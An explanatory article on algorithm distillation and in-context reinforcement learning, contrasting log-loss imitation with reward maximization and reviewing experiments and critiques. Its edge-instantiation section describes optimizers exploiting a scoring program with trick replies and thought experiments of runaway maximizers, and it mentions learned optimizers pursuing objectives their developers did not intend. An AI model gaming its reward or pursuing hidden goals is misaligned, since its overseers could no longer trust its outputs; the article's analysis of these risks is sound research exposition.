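# Imitating optimizing processes: algorithm distillation and in-context reinforcement learning

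## Matching a distribution and maximizing a reward

In imitation learning, a model learns to act by predicting what a demonstrator did. The demonstrator can be a person, a fixed program or another trained system. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things out, receives a numerical score, and changes to score higher. Developers of large language models commonly use both, first training a model to predict text and then adjusting it with scores.

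Prediction training and reward training overlap when the demonstrator is itself a reinforcement-learning agent, a strong game player, or a program that searches for good moves. The imitator is trained only to predict behaviour and receives no score, but that behaviour comes from a process that optimizes for one. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict the actions of agents that were still learning, a method they call algorithm distillation. What such an imitator does depends first on the optimum of each kind of training, which one can work out exactly for simple cases.

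### Policies, rewards and two ways of learning

An agent in a maze observes the walls around it and chooses a direction. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the agent's *policy* as a function from its observation to a probability distribution over actions. The agent draws its action from this distribution. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, a number, perhaps 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other step. An *episode* is one run through the maze from start to finish. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1. The *task* consists of the layout, the effect of each action, and the rule that assigns the reward. If the exit moves, the agent faces a new task, even if the maze looks the same from where it stands.

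Language models fit the same scheme. The prompt is the observation, the reply is the action, and a grade for the reply is the reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole reply as a single action, so an episode lasts one step. The *value* of a policy is then its average reward over the questions people ask and the replies the policy gives.

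A neural network's behaviour depends on its input and on its weights, the numbers set during training. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent improves by changing its weights as it gains experience. Some trained agents can also improve with their weights frozen. Their input includes a record of their earlier attempts at the task, and their choices get better as the record grows. Laskin and colleagues call these two kinds of improvement *in-weights* and *in-context* learning. In-context reinforcement learning is in-context learning that improves reward. Moeini and colleagues report a common hypothesis that the network does this by running some reinforcement-learning algorithm within a single pass from input to output.

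Developers can produce such agents by training directly on reward or by supervised training, in which the model learns to give high probability to actions in a stored dataset. Algorithm distillation and ordinary language model pretraining are both supervised, and both use the same penalty, the log loss.

### Log loss and its minimum

Before each item in the data, the model gives a probability Q(y) to every item y that could come next. If y comes next, the loss is −ln Q(y), which is 0 when Q(y) is 100%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. Training lowers the average loss over the data. This loss is also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy.

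Suppose the data really follow a distribution P. The average loss is then −Σ P(y) ln Q(y), and one can split it in two by adding and subtracting Σ P(y) ln P(y):

−Σ P(y) ln Q(y) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y) + Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

The first term on the right is the *entropy* of the data, H(P), which measures how unpredictable the data are. It does not depend on Q, so training does not change it. The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from data to model, KL(P‖Q), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

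The KL divergence is never negative, and the proof takes one line. Because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x,

−KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [Q(y) / P(y)] ≤ Σ P(y) [Q(y) / P(y) − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0,

with equality only when Q(y) = P(y) for every y. So the average loss has a floor at H(P), and exactly one model reaches it: the model whose probabilities are the data's own. A loss with this property is "strictly proper", and *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) gives it as one of the reasons for building a theory of learning on log loss.

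Predictions depend on what came before, and the argument holds separately for each preceding input. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the data's *conditional* distribution, the frequency with which each continuation follows each input. For language models, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write the lowest achievable loss as a conditional entropy, which depends only on the text and falls as the model is given more of the preceding text. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) uses the same sum for behaviour cloning, the supervised learning of a demonstrator's actions. Behaviour cloning chooses the policy π that minimizes the sum of ln(1/π(a|x)) over every recorded action a in its situation x. With enough data, and a model flexible enough to represent the demonstrator, this policy takes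 each action as often as the demonstrator did in the same situation, mistakes included.

Actual models don't reach the minimum loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fits the measured loss as a constant "irreducible" part, which estimates the entropy of the data under plausible assumptions, plus a "reducible" part, which approximates the KL divergence and shrinks smoothly as computation grows. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the gap to the minimum shrank with more training text at close to the rate they had predicted from the text's statistics alone, though they tested this on only two datasets, one of machine-written short stories and one of Wikipedia articles. The argument also constrains the model only on inputs that occur in the data, a limit that is less a matter of scale. Predictions for inputs that never occur don't affect the loss, so what the model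 does there depends on how its training happens to generalize.

### Three replies

Suppose a demonstrator answers a question with one of three replies, which a scoring program rewards with 1, 2 and 10 points. The demonstrator gives the 1-point reply 70% of the time, the 2-point reply 29% and the 10-point reply 1%. Its mean reward is 0.70 × 1 + 0.29 × 2 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.38.

A model that minimizes log loss on this demonstrator's answers, which I'll call the matcher, learns the same probabilities of 70, 29 and 1%, and so gets the same mean reward of 1.38. Its loss is then the entropy of the demonstrator's distribution, about 0.65. Raising the probability of the 10-point reply to 10% and scaling the other two down to make room would increase the mean reward to 2.16. It would also increase the loss to about 0.73, so further training on the same data would push the probability back to 1%. The rewards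 do not appear in the loss formula, so training on the same answers would produce the same matcher even if the 10-point reply were worth minus 10.

A reward maximizer adjusts its probabilities to make the mean reward as large as possible. Shifting probability from the 2-point or 1-point reply to the 10-point reply always raises the mean, so the maximizer ends up always giving the 10-point reply and earns 10. The demonstrator's 1% has no effect on this result. It matters only during learning, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to happen to try the 10-point reply before it can favour it.

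Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, set out this contrast between *reward maximization* and *distribution matching*, and they also analyse a common compromise between them. Developers often start from a pretrained model a(x) and maximize reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence of the new model from the old one. Korbak and colleagues prove that the best policy under this rule gives each output a probability proportional to a(x)·e^(r(x)/β), where r is the reward. Applied to the three replies, with the matcher as the starting model, the formula gives the following (rounded):

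| Policy | 1-point reply | 2-point reply | 10-point reply | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | 70% | 29% | 1% | 1.38 |
| Penalty with β = 10 | 67% | 31% | 2% | 1.52 |
| Penalty with β = 2 | 34% | 23% | 43% | 5.13 |
| Penalty with β = 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 9.85 |
| Maximizer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 |

As β falls, the optimum moves quickly from one extreme to the other because the reward is in an exponent. A penalized maximizer still matches a distribution, but one that the reward has tilted.

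Matching the distribution can be worse than maximizing reward. If the 10-point reply really is five times as good as the next best, a model that gives it once in a hundred tries makes poor use of its training data. Joshi and colleagues argue that for most question answering, the true goal is to maximize reward. A competitor at the International Mathematical Olympiad needs one complete solution to each problem and doesn't need to reproduce the mix of styles, wordings and spacings in other people's solutions. Joshi and colleagues also prove that minimizing log loss can fail to produce good answers even when the rule for correctness is simple, because the demonstrator's habits may be far harder to learn than the rule.

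### Edge instantiation

The case for matching is stronger when the measured reward can differ from the quality it is meant to measure. A scoring program may give a 10 to an excellent reply, or to a strange one that happens to trigger a high score. The general worry, called *edge instantiation*, is that the output that scores highest on a stated goal tends to be an extreme case that the people who stated the goal did not have in mind.

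The *edge instantiation* entry on the Alignment Forum illustrates this with an exchange between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Hibbard suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, and Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill space with microscopic smiling faces. This outcome results from maximization as well as from ambiguity in the word "smile". A system that picked at random among all the things that count as smiles would usually pick something fairly ordinary, whereas a system that maximizes the number of smiles makes each one as small as possible. The entry credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to drive unconstrained features to extreme values.

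Obvious fixes can fail, at least on paper. A machine told to fill a cauldron, with more water counting as better, floods the room. If it is limited to moving 50 kilograms of material, it builds helpers that flood the room for it. If the goal is all-or-nothing, so that four buckets earn full marks and more water earns nothing extra, the machine can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by filling the cauldron again and again in case something goes wrong. These are thought experiments about very capable agents, and the entry calls the problem "hypothesized". A milder version occurs in language models. Korbak and colleagues note that plain reinforcement learning against toxic text can reduce a model to producing a single sequence that is nonsensical but not toxic.

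By comparison, log loss looks safer, as the three replies show. If the 10-point reply is a trick on the scoring program, the maximizer plays the trick every time and the matcher plays it once in a hundred. At the optimum, the matcher gives zero probability to outputs that never appear in the data. A more capable maximizer searches more widely and can produce outputs further from anything its designers imagined, while a more capable matcher stays closer to the data. The matcher's safety is still limited, because a system that plays the trick 1% of the time plays it ten thousand times in a million questions of this kind.

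### A demonstrator that has already learned

Suppose the only change is that the demonstrator has been trained by reinforcement learning on the same scoring program. It now gives the 10-point reply, which was rare in the first dataset, 95% of the time. A fresh model is trained on its answers with the same log loss. The derivation above still applies, so the loss is again lowest when the model matches the data's distribution, and the matcher also gives the 10-point reply 95% of the time. Its mean reward is between 9.55 and 9.60, depending on how the remaining 5% divides. This model never received a reward, but it has learned the 10-point reply from the demonstrator, whether that reply is a good answer or a trick.

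A model that imitates a demonstrator can pick up a strong habit of giving one reply to one question, but it might also reproduce the procedure the demonstrator used to find that reply, and that procedure can work on questions the demonstrator never met. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A *learned optimizer*, which they call a mesa-optimizer, is a trained model that does this kind of work, searching for or learning actions that score well on some objective, whether or not its developers intended it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a model could take extreme actions in pursuit of its own objective, which may differ from the one its developers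 trained it on.

The first matcher was *moderate*, meaning roughly that it did not push the measured reward as high as it could. An imitator's moderation could come from how it learns or from what it imitates. The loss may explain it, since it kept the 10-point reply at 1% where a maximizer would have raised it to 100%. The data may also explain it, since the same loss gave that reply 95% once the demonstrator had learned to pursue points.

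## Algorithm distillation: imitating an agent while it learns

The demonstrator in the last example had finished learning before anyone recorded its answers, so an imitator could copy only the finished behaviour. Laskin and colleagues recorded agents from their first aimless attempts to their last good ones, and trained a model to predict every action. They hypothesised that the model would have to learn how the agents improved in order to predict accurately. It could then improve at a new task by itself, with its weights fixed.

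Other groups had already trained large sequence models to imitate reinforcement-learning agents, but those models did not improve by trial and error. Gato, a single model that acts in many different environments, needed an expert's demonstration before it could adapt to a new task. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which plays many Atari games, needed further training of its weights. The idea for algorithm distillation came from Laskin and colleagues' suspicion that the training data didn't show agents learning, either because the records came from agents that had stopped learning or because the model's input was too short. One earlier model for Atari games had an input of 10 to 17 steps, in games that can run for thousands, and an agent hardly changes in 17 steps.

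### A learning algorithm as a policy with a long memory

An ordinary policy depends only on the current observation. The choices of a learning agent depend on much more, because everything it has observed, done and received has shaped its weights. Laskin and colleagues call this record the agent's *history* and write it as

h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, …, o_t, a_t, r_t),

where o, a and r are the observation, action and reward at each step. They then define an *algorithm* as a function from a long history and a current observation to a probability distribution over actions. "Long" means long enough to span the agent's learning updates, which in practice means several episodes. The definition leaves out the weights and the update rule. A different machine that computes the same function in some other way counts as the same algorithm.

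Once an algorithm is a kind of policy, behaviour cloning applies to it. Take N tasks, run the *source algorithm* (the one to imitate) on each, and keep the N histories. The model P_θ, with weights θ, then minimizes

L(θ) = −Σ_n Σ_t ln P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t),

where n runs over the tasks and t over the steps of each history. This is the log loss of the previous section, applied only to actions. The model need not predict observations or rewards. The loss still gives no credit for earning reward, but the rewards now appear in the model's input, and a model that ignored them would predict badly. In these experiments the observation does not reveal the goal, so the rewards in the history are the best evidence of where the source agent will head next.

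To predict a learning agent's actions accurately, a model must predict the agent's improvement. Suppose the source agent moved towards its goal 40, 45, 50 and 55% of the time in the last four episodes, and will do so 60% of the time in the next one. A model that reproduces the average behaviour in its input predicts 47.5%, and its average loss is 0.704 per action. A model that carries the trend forward predicts 60%, and its loss is 0.673, so training favours it by about 0.03 per action. If the input is so short that the agent improves only from 59 to 60% over it, copying the recent behaviour raises the loss by just 0.0002, and training barely favours predicting the improvement.

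Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive the model with the lowest possible loss. Write x for the record so far and M for the task, which the model never observes directly. The best model gives each action its true frequency after x, and Bayes' rule splits that frequency by task:

P(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) · P(a | x, M)

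The first factor is the probability that the task is M, given the record. The second is the probability that the source algorithm would take action a in that task after that record. Ma and colleagues interpret the formula as the model first inferring which task it probably faces, then acting as the source algorithm would act there.

A source algorithm that chooses from its record alone chooses the same way after the same record, whatever the task. If the record is complete, the second factor therefore does not depend on M, and the sum is the source's own rule. The average over tasks matters when the record omits something that influenced the source. For example, Laskin and colleagues used one source algorithm that runs 100 actors in parallel on a shared network, and they saved each actor's history separately. One actor may start walking to a goal that another actor found. The reason for the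 move is not in its own history, so the best an imitator can do is spread its probability over the tasks that are still possible.

### Collecting, training and starting from nothing

To collect the data, Laskin and colleagues drew a task at random, trained a new source agent on it until it converged, and saved the agent's whole training history. They repeated this for many tasks. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can serve as the source, because the method uses only the record of its behaviour.

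They then trained a sequence model on the histories, using a small four-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's computation grows with the square of the input length, so processing whole histories would have taken too much. Each training example was instead a random stretch of consecutive steps from one history, long enough to span several episodes. In most experiments, they also hid a random 30% of the input items, which reduced overfitting.

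Testing starts with a new task and an empty input. The model chooses an action, the environment returns a reward and the next observation, and all three are added to the input. Once the input is full, each new step replaces the oldest one. The model receives no demonstration or task label.

### One run in the Dark Room

The simplest test environment, the Dark Room, is a 9-by-9 grid with a hidden goal. The agent observes only its own coordinates, and can step left, right, up or down, or stay put. It starts each 20-step episode at the centre. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the goal, and 0 otherwise.

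The following example run uses these rules and invented numbers. The goal is three squares right of the centre and two squares down, five steps away, and the model's input holds 80 steps, or four episodes.

At the start of the first episode, the input is empty. The source agents moved almost at random at the beginning of their training histories, so the model spreads its probability over all five actions. A random walk of 20 steps visits about ten of the 81 squares. Suppose the model misses the goal in both of the first two episodes. The input now holds 40 steps with no reward. In the training histories, the source agents were still wandering during long stretches without reward, so the model continues to explore.

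On the fourteenth step of the third episode the agent lands on the goal and receives a 1. The input now contains a square with a reward beside it. In the training histories, source agents tended to return to such squares, and did so more reliably as training went on. When the fourth episode puts the agent back at the centre, the model now gives "right" and "down" higher probabilities than "left" and "up". The agent takes a detour, reaches the goal on the ninth step and stays there, for a return of 12. A few episodes later it walks straight there in five steps and scores 16, the maximum. By then the failed searches have dropped out of the input, leaving only successful episodes.

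Real runs are slower and less tidy than this example. Laskin and colleagues continued theirs for 1,000 episodes. The example also doesn't show whether the model has learned a learning algorithm or a simpler habit of returning to where the reward was, and researchers disagree about which it is.

### The test environments

Laskin and colleagues chose environments where a model must explore to succeed on a new task. Each environment has many possible tasks, the observation does not reveal which one the agent faces, and episodes are short enough for several to fit in the model's input. Most Atari games don't meet the last two conditions, because the screen often shows what to do and the episodes are long.

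| Environment | What varies between tasks | Episode | Reward | Source algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Bandit | which of 10 arms pay | 100 pulls | depends on the arm | UCB |
| Dark Room | goal square in a 9×9 room | 20 steps | 1 for every step at the goal | A3C, 2,000 histories |
| Dark Room (Hard) | goal square in a 17×17 room | 20 steps | 1, once only | A3C, 2,000 histories |
| Dark Key-to-Door | key and door squares in a 9×9 room | 50 steps | 1 for the key, then 1 for the door | A3C, 2,000 histories |
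| Watermaze | position of a hidden platform | 50 steps | 1 at the platform | DQN, 4,000 histories |

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. The Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, or UCB, adds a bonus to each arm's average payout so far and pulls the arm with the highest total. An arm's bonus shrinks as the agent pulls it more often, so UCB explores at first and later favors the arms with the best averages. In this version of the problem, the reward was under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time during training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time during testing. A model that had only memorized "try the odd arms" would do badly on the test.

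In Key-to-Door, the key and the door are on two hidden squares, and the agent gets a reward for the door only after finding the key. Each can be in any of 81 places, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 tasks, and the model trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. The agent starts each episode at a random square, whereas in the other rooms it always starts at the centre.

Watermaze is based on a classic experiment with animals in a pool. The agent moves through a three-dimensional scene and receives images of 72 by 96 pixels, with coloured patterns on the walls to steer by. It chooses among eight ways of moving and turning. The platform can be anywhere on a continuous surface, so there are infinitely many tasks.

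The source algorithm in the three Dark environments was A3C, which trains one network on the experience of many actors at once, in this case 100. In Watermaze it was DQN, which learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action. DQN ran with 16 actors.

### Results against three comparisons

The first comparison is with the source algorithm, trained from scratch on the test task. The second is with *expert distillation* (ED), which uses the same model, long input and log loss, but trains only on records from agents that had finished learning.

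The third comparison, RL², is a 2016 method that trains a recurrent network directly on reward. The network keeps its internal memory across episodes of the same task, and training maximizes the total reward over a series of episodes, 10 in the Dark environments and 30 in Watermaze. Exploring in the first episode can increase the reward in later ones, so the network learns to explore. RL² acts in the environments while it trains, whereas algorithm distillation learns from stored records. Laskin and colleagues trained RL² on a billion steps of experience and treated its final score as an approximate upper bound.

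On the bandit, algorithm distillation and RL² both learned reliably when the test resembled the training. Expert distillation beat random guessing but was far behind the other two. When the pattern of rewards was reversed, algorithm distillation still came close to UCB, and RL² did worse. The reversal is a useful check because a model that copied the average behaviour in the training data would get the wrong answer. It is a mild check, though, because UCB has no preference between odd and even arms, so a model that computes something close to UCB's rule would pass easily.

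Algorithm distillation improved over the course of each run in all the room and maze environments. It matched the final score of RL² in the Dark environments and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. In Key-to-Door, it was near-optimal on tasks that were mostly new to it. The source algorithm finished with a slightly higher score, but it needed many more steps to get there and a separate set of weights for each task, while algorithm distillation used one set for all of them. The scores are averages over 100 runs per environment, from five separately trained models on 20 test tasks each.

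In the hardest room, which is 17×17, the agent receives a single reward of 1, so the reward is 0 at nearly every step in its history. Laskin and colleagues got better results there with label smoothing, which trains the model towards a mixture of 80% the recorded action and 20% a uniform distribution over all five actions. The loss is then lowest for a model that gives each action a probability of at least 4%, however rarely the source took it. Some of the model's exploration in that room may therefore come from the altered loss rather than from the source, which slightly weakens the claim of pure imitation.

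### Why records of experts are not enough

Expert distillation stayed flat or got worse in both Dark Rooms and in Watermaze. In the Dark Room example, an expert's record shows the agent walking five steps straight to the goal and then staying there. The training data contain thousands of such walks, to many different squares, and no searches. At the start of a new task, the best prediction from this data is a walk straight to one of those squares. If no reward arrives, the input shows an agent that has walked straight to the wrong square, which never happens in the data. Log loss does not constrain the model's predictions for such inputs, so the model has not been trained to look elsewhere.

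Laskin and colleagues found an exception that supports this explanation. Expert distillation improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where each episode starts at a random square. The agent sometimes starts next to the key and finds it without searching, and from then on its record resembles an expert's.

A further experiment tested whether the models could improve from different starting levels. The researchers filled each model's input with records from agents at different stages of training, from nearly random to nearly expert, on tasks held out from training. The expert-distilled model performed at about the level of the agent in its input, improving slightly at best. The algorithm distillation model improved from every starting level until it was near-optimal, and got there sooner when the agent in its input was better. The two models had the same architecture, input length and loss, and differed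 only in whether their training data showed agents learning. This comparison is some of the clearest evidence that what an imitator can do depends on the process it imitates.

### How much context and how many tasks

Laskin and colleagues trained versions of the model with inputs of different lengths and found that the input had to cover two to four episodes before the model learned a near-optimal algorithm. (They name the environment as Dark Room in the text but as Key-to-Door in the figure caption.) The first signs of learning appeared when the input was about one episode long. They explain that at the start of a new episode, an input of that length still holds most of the previous one. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a short input gives the model almost no reason to predict improvement.

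The number of training tasks mattered even more. In Key-to-Door, models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks showed no in-context learning on new ones. Models trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks improved somewhat over 300 episodes but never became good. The best models trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks, about 18% and 37% of all the tasks in the environment. A possible explanation, which Laskin and colleagues did not test, is that a model with few training tasks can lower its loss by memorizing where each goal is. With a thousand tasks, it may be easier to use the rewards in its input. Training on so many tasks is demanding because each one requires an entire run of reinforcement learning.

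Larger transformers also did better. A recurrent network learned in context too, though less well than a transformer, so the effect is not specific to transformers.

Later work found that algorithm distillation is unreliable to train and needs a lot of data. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, note that the loss does not reliably show whether the model has learned to learn in context, and that this ability can fade with further training. They trained on 1,000 histories from 60 Dark Room goals, using randomly chosen settings and at most 10,000 updates per run. Ordinary algorithm distillation needed more than 400 attempts to find good settings.

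Zisman and colleagues then replaced one layer of the transformer with a fixed pattern-matcher that finds earlier occurrences of the latest few items in the input. This version needed just over 20 attempts. In Key-to-Door, it performed nearly optimally with 100 training goals, while plain algorithm distillation stalled. They report that it needs up to 27 times less data, but this is relative to the roughly 2,000 tasks in the original experiment. The original method also did well with 1,212 tasks, so the saving may be smaller when compared with the least data that method needs. With only 10 goals in the Dark Room, neither version generalized.

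### Scaling the method since 2022

The original experiments used small models in simple worlds, and several groups have since tried to extend the method. In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) addressed the shortage of data by building a dataset from a grid world in which each task has its own hidden rules. For example, placing two objects side by side may replace them with a new one. In the hardest tasks, the agent must trigger nine rules in the right order before it can reach the goal. The dataset covers 28,876 tasks, with 32 histories for each and about 112.6 billion steps in total. Collecting it took 50,000 GPU-hours.

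The source agents could not learn the hardest tasks from scratch, so Nikulin and colleagues first trained one agent on 65,000 tasks with the rules visible. They then hid the rules and let copies of this agent continue training on one task each. Many histories therefore begin with an agent that is already fairly good, which the researchers acknowledge may hurt the imitator.

With a simpler version of the dataset, algorithm distillation raised its average return on 1,024 new tasks from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes. The full dataset gave a similar result faster. The source agents had ended near 0.9 on their own tasks, though the comparison is a little unfair because an average history in the dataset runs for about 2,700 episodes. Algorithm distillation also fell short on its training tasks, solving those with few rules but doing worse as the number of rules grew. So besides its trouble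 generalizing, the model had not yet learned to imitate the harder histories well enough to solve the tasks they came from.

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, moved from grids to simulated robots and industrial control. Their model has 300 million parameters, an input of 8,192 steps, and training data from 87 tasks in four domains, with 222.7 million steps. To avoid running reinforcement learning from scratch for every history, they took a finished agent for each task and mixed random noise into its actions:

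action = (1 − ε) × (the finished agent's action) + ε × (a random action)

The same fixed policy acts throughout, with less and less noise as ε falls from 1 to 0. The recorded behaviour goes from random to expert, so it looks like a learning curve although no agent is learning. Such a record is easier to produce than a real learning history, and is a somewhat different thing to imitate.

The Vintix model also replaces log loss with the squared difference between predicted and recorded actions, which is minimized by predicting the average action. If the demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the prediction that minimizes the loss is to drive straight into it. The model therefore does not match a distribution in the sense of the previous section.

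Starting from an empty input, the Vintix model improved over its episodes and came close to the demonstrators' performance on its training tasks. It also handled altered versions of familiar tasks, such as a simulated body under 10% more or less gravity. On new tasks it mostly failed. Polubarov and colleagues report that it reached 47% of the expert's score on unlocking a door with a robot arm and 31% on opening a door with a pair of robot hands. It did no better than random at picking an object out of a bin, and worse than random at lifting a kettle. They point to the small number of training tasks as the reason, since 87 is far fewer than even the toy experiments used.

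Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) describe algorithm distillation's generalization to new tasks as limited, and their next model, Vintix II, uses the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) instead. DPT trains a model to predict the best action from a shuffled record of steps in a task. Vintix II has 928 million parameters and was trained on 709.7 million steps from 209 tasks in ten domains. With demonstrations of a new task in its input, it reached more than 75% of the demonstrator's score in four of the domains. Without demonstrations, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains but lagged on the two robot-manipulation benchmarks.

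The change of method may not explain all of the gain, because Vintix II also had more than twice as many training tasks, three times as much data and a larger model, and it replaced the squared error with a loss that can represent several distinct good actions. The evidence also conflicts. Nikulin and colleagues could not get DPT to learn in context at all, even on their simplest tasks, and they blamed the hidden information in their grid world.

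Input length is another obstacle. The history of any ambitious task is far longer than a transformer can practically process, and whatever drops out of the input is lost. Ma and colleagues' *recurrent algorithm distillation* adds a second transformer that compresses older steps into a small, fixed-size set of numbers each time the input fills up. They tested it on a bandit task in which the agent pulls arms 50 times, goes through an interruption of meaningless steps with no reward, and then pulls 50 more times. Ordinary algorithm distillation with a short input lost the first half and started exploring again. With an input longer than the whole training record, it retained the first half when the interruption lasted 50 steps, as in training, but did much worse when the interruption lasted 100 or 200 steps. The recurrent version still matched UCB at those lengths.

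In other tests, the recurrent version generally equalled or beat the original with a shorter input. On simulated robot-arm tasks it used 300 input items instead of 1,200, and 7% of the original's computation per action. The savings were smaller in Key-to-Door, where it used 216 items instead of 300 and 42% of the computation. Ma and colleagues say its main weakness is unstable training, and in the bandit test it was the slowest model to converge. Their environments are also about as small as those used in 2022, so the results show that the method can work with less computation, but not yet that it works on long and complicated tasks.

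In nearly all of these tests, the task stays the same for the whole run. Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that more experience therefore almost always provides more evidence about one fixed problem. If the goal moved halfway through, the earlier successful episodes in the input would lead the agent to the wrong place, and it would have to discount them to recover. A test with a fixed goal cannot distinguish an agent that can do this from one that simply returns to wherever it last found a reward.

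## A reinforcement-learning algorithm, or copying what worked last time

A model trained by algorithm distillation gets more reward in later episodes than in earlier ones, even though its weights are fixed. Laskin and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to do reinforcement learning. But at least three different processes would produce rising reward, so it isn't conclusive evidence.

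The model could be running a *general learning algorithm*, estimating from its record how good each action is, trying the actions it is still unsure about, and continuing to improve even in tasks unlike any in its training data. It could be doing *task inference*, using the record to work out which training task it faces and then acting as that task requires. Or it could be relying on *repetition*, finding an earlier success in its input and doing the same thing again.

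On tasks close to the training data, all three can lead to the same behaviour. They can lead to different behaviour when the new task differs in kind, when an earlier success was luck, or when the best course of action has not yet appeared in the record. Moeini and colleagues mention task inference as one hypothesis for why early agents of this type, trained directly on reward, generalized so little. On this hypothesis, the network identifies the training tasks most similar to the new one and acts as if it were in one of them. The same survey defines reinforcement-learning algorithms broadly enough to include imitation learning, so a model that copies a good demonstration would count as running one. The dispute over algorithm distillation is about the narrower question of whether the model could still learn where copying is not enough.

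### One reward gives the goal away

The AI safety researcher Sam Marks made the best-known case against the strong reading in 2022, soon after the algorithm distillation results appeared. He first argued that the 81 tasks in the Dark Room share the same grid, moves and starting square, and differ only in which square holds the goal, so they count as different tasks only under a very narrow notion of "task".

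He next argues that a single reward identifies the task completely, because the square where the agent receives a 1 is the goal, and the goal never moves. A model can therefore do well with a simple rule: if an earlier episode in the input ended with a reward, walk to the square where it ended, and otherwise wander. The rule doesn't require planning, estimating how good each action is, or weighing exploration against reward. It also predicts the source agents' behaviour fairly well, since they wander at the start of their training and walk to the goal at the end, so log loss would favour it.

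Marks expected a few refinements. The model might act more clumsily when the agent in its input looks clumsy, or try a different part of the room after a failed episode. He doubted that such behaviors together amounted to a learned optimizer.

By a rough calculation, an agent that wanders over about ten squares per episode finds the goal in about one episode in eight, averaged over all possible goals, and much less often when the goal is in a corner. After one success, the rule earns close to the maximum in every later episode. Over the 1,000 episodes of a test run, it would finish near the optimum for most goals, and it would need far fewer steps than the source algorithm, which changes its weights a little at a time.

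Several results that seemed to favour a learned algorithm therefore fit the rule too. Laskin and colleagues filled the model's input with records of half-trained agents and found that the model improved on all of them. But a half-trained agent occasionally reaches the goal, and the rule requires only one such visit. In another experiment, they recorded a source algorithm with a single actor on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks, kept only every tenth episode, and trained a model on these shortened histories. The model learned much faster than its source. It may have imitated a learner that improves ten times as much per episode, or it may only have needed to see one success.

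### Why copying an expert fails

The comparison with expert distillation looks like a problem for Marks, because a model trained on experts also sees many episodes ending at a goal. He replied that the reward is uninformative in expert records because every episode ends with one, so the model cannot learn to act differently when the reward is missing. He guessed that at test time such a model picks some goal square from its training data and walks there again and again, whether or not it gets a reward.

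Laskin and colleagues attributed the failure to the lack of exploration in the expert data. Marks agreed that the model trained on that data does not explore. He disagreed about the algorithm distillation model, which he thought was imitating an incompetent beginner rather than searching deliberately.

His account can be extended to the difference between expert records and learning histories. In expert records, "go where the last episode ended" is always a good prediction, so the model can ignore the rewards. In learning histories it is often wrong, because many early episodes end at an arbitrary square, and the reward shows which episodes to copy. Learning histories may therefore teach a model to check for a reward before copying, and perhaps not much else. This also fits the earlier finding that the expert-distilled model stayed at about the level of the agent in its input.

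Marks said he would change his mind if a model trained on Dark Room tasks could learn from its own experience to collect keys and unlock boxes. He would take that as strong evidence that the model had learned a reasonably general reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Other readers at the time thought some distillation might be happening alongside the simple rule. One pointed to Watermaze, where the agent receives colour images rather than coordinates and has to work out from them where the platform was. This makes the platform harder to find again, but the agent still only has to return to a fixed place. Others thought the result was unsurprising even if the model had learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm, since a model that can simulate an agent ought to be able to simulate one that learns.

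### The reversed bandit and the unseen keys

Two of the 2022 experiments put the model in situations it had mostly not met in training. In the bandit experiment, the reward was mostly on odd-numbered arms during training and mostly on even-numbered arms during testing, but algorithm distillation still came close to UCB. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue that memorized training tasks cannot explain this result, and that the only plausible explanation seems to be a reinforcement-learning algorithm running inside the network.

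The first half of that argument is sound for a crude form of task inference, because a model that only matched the new bandit to typical training bandits would keep pulling odd arms. But the test is less strict than it sounds. Odd arms were favoured only 95% of the time, so the training data probably contained some bandits that favoured even arms.

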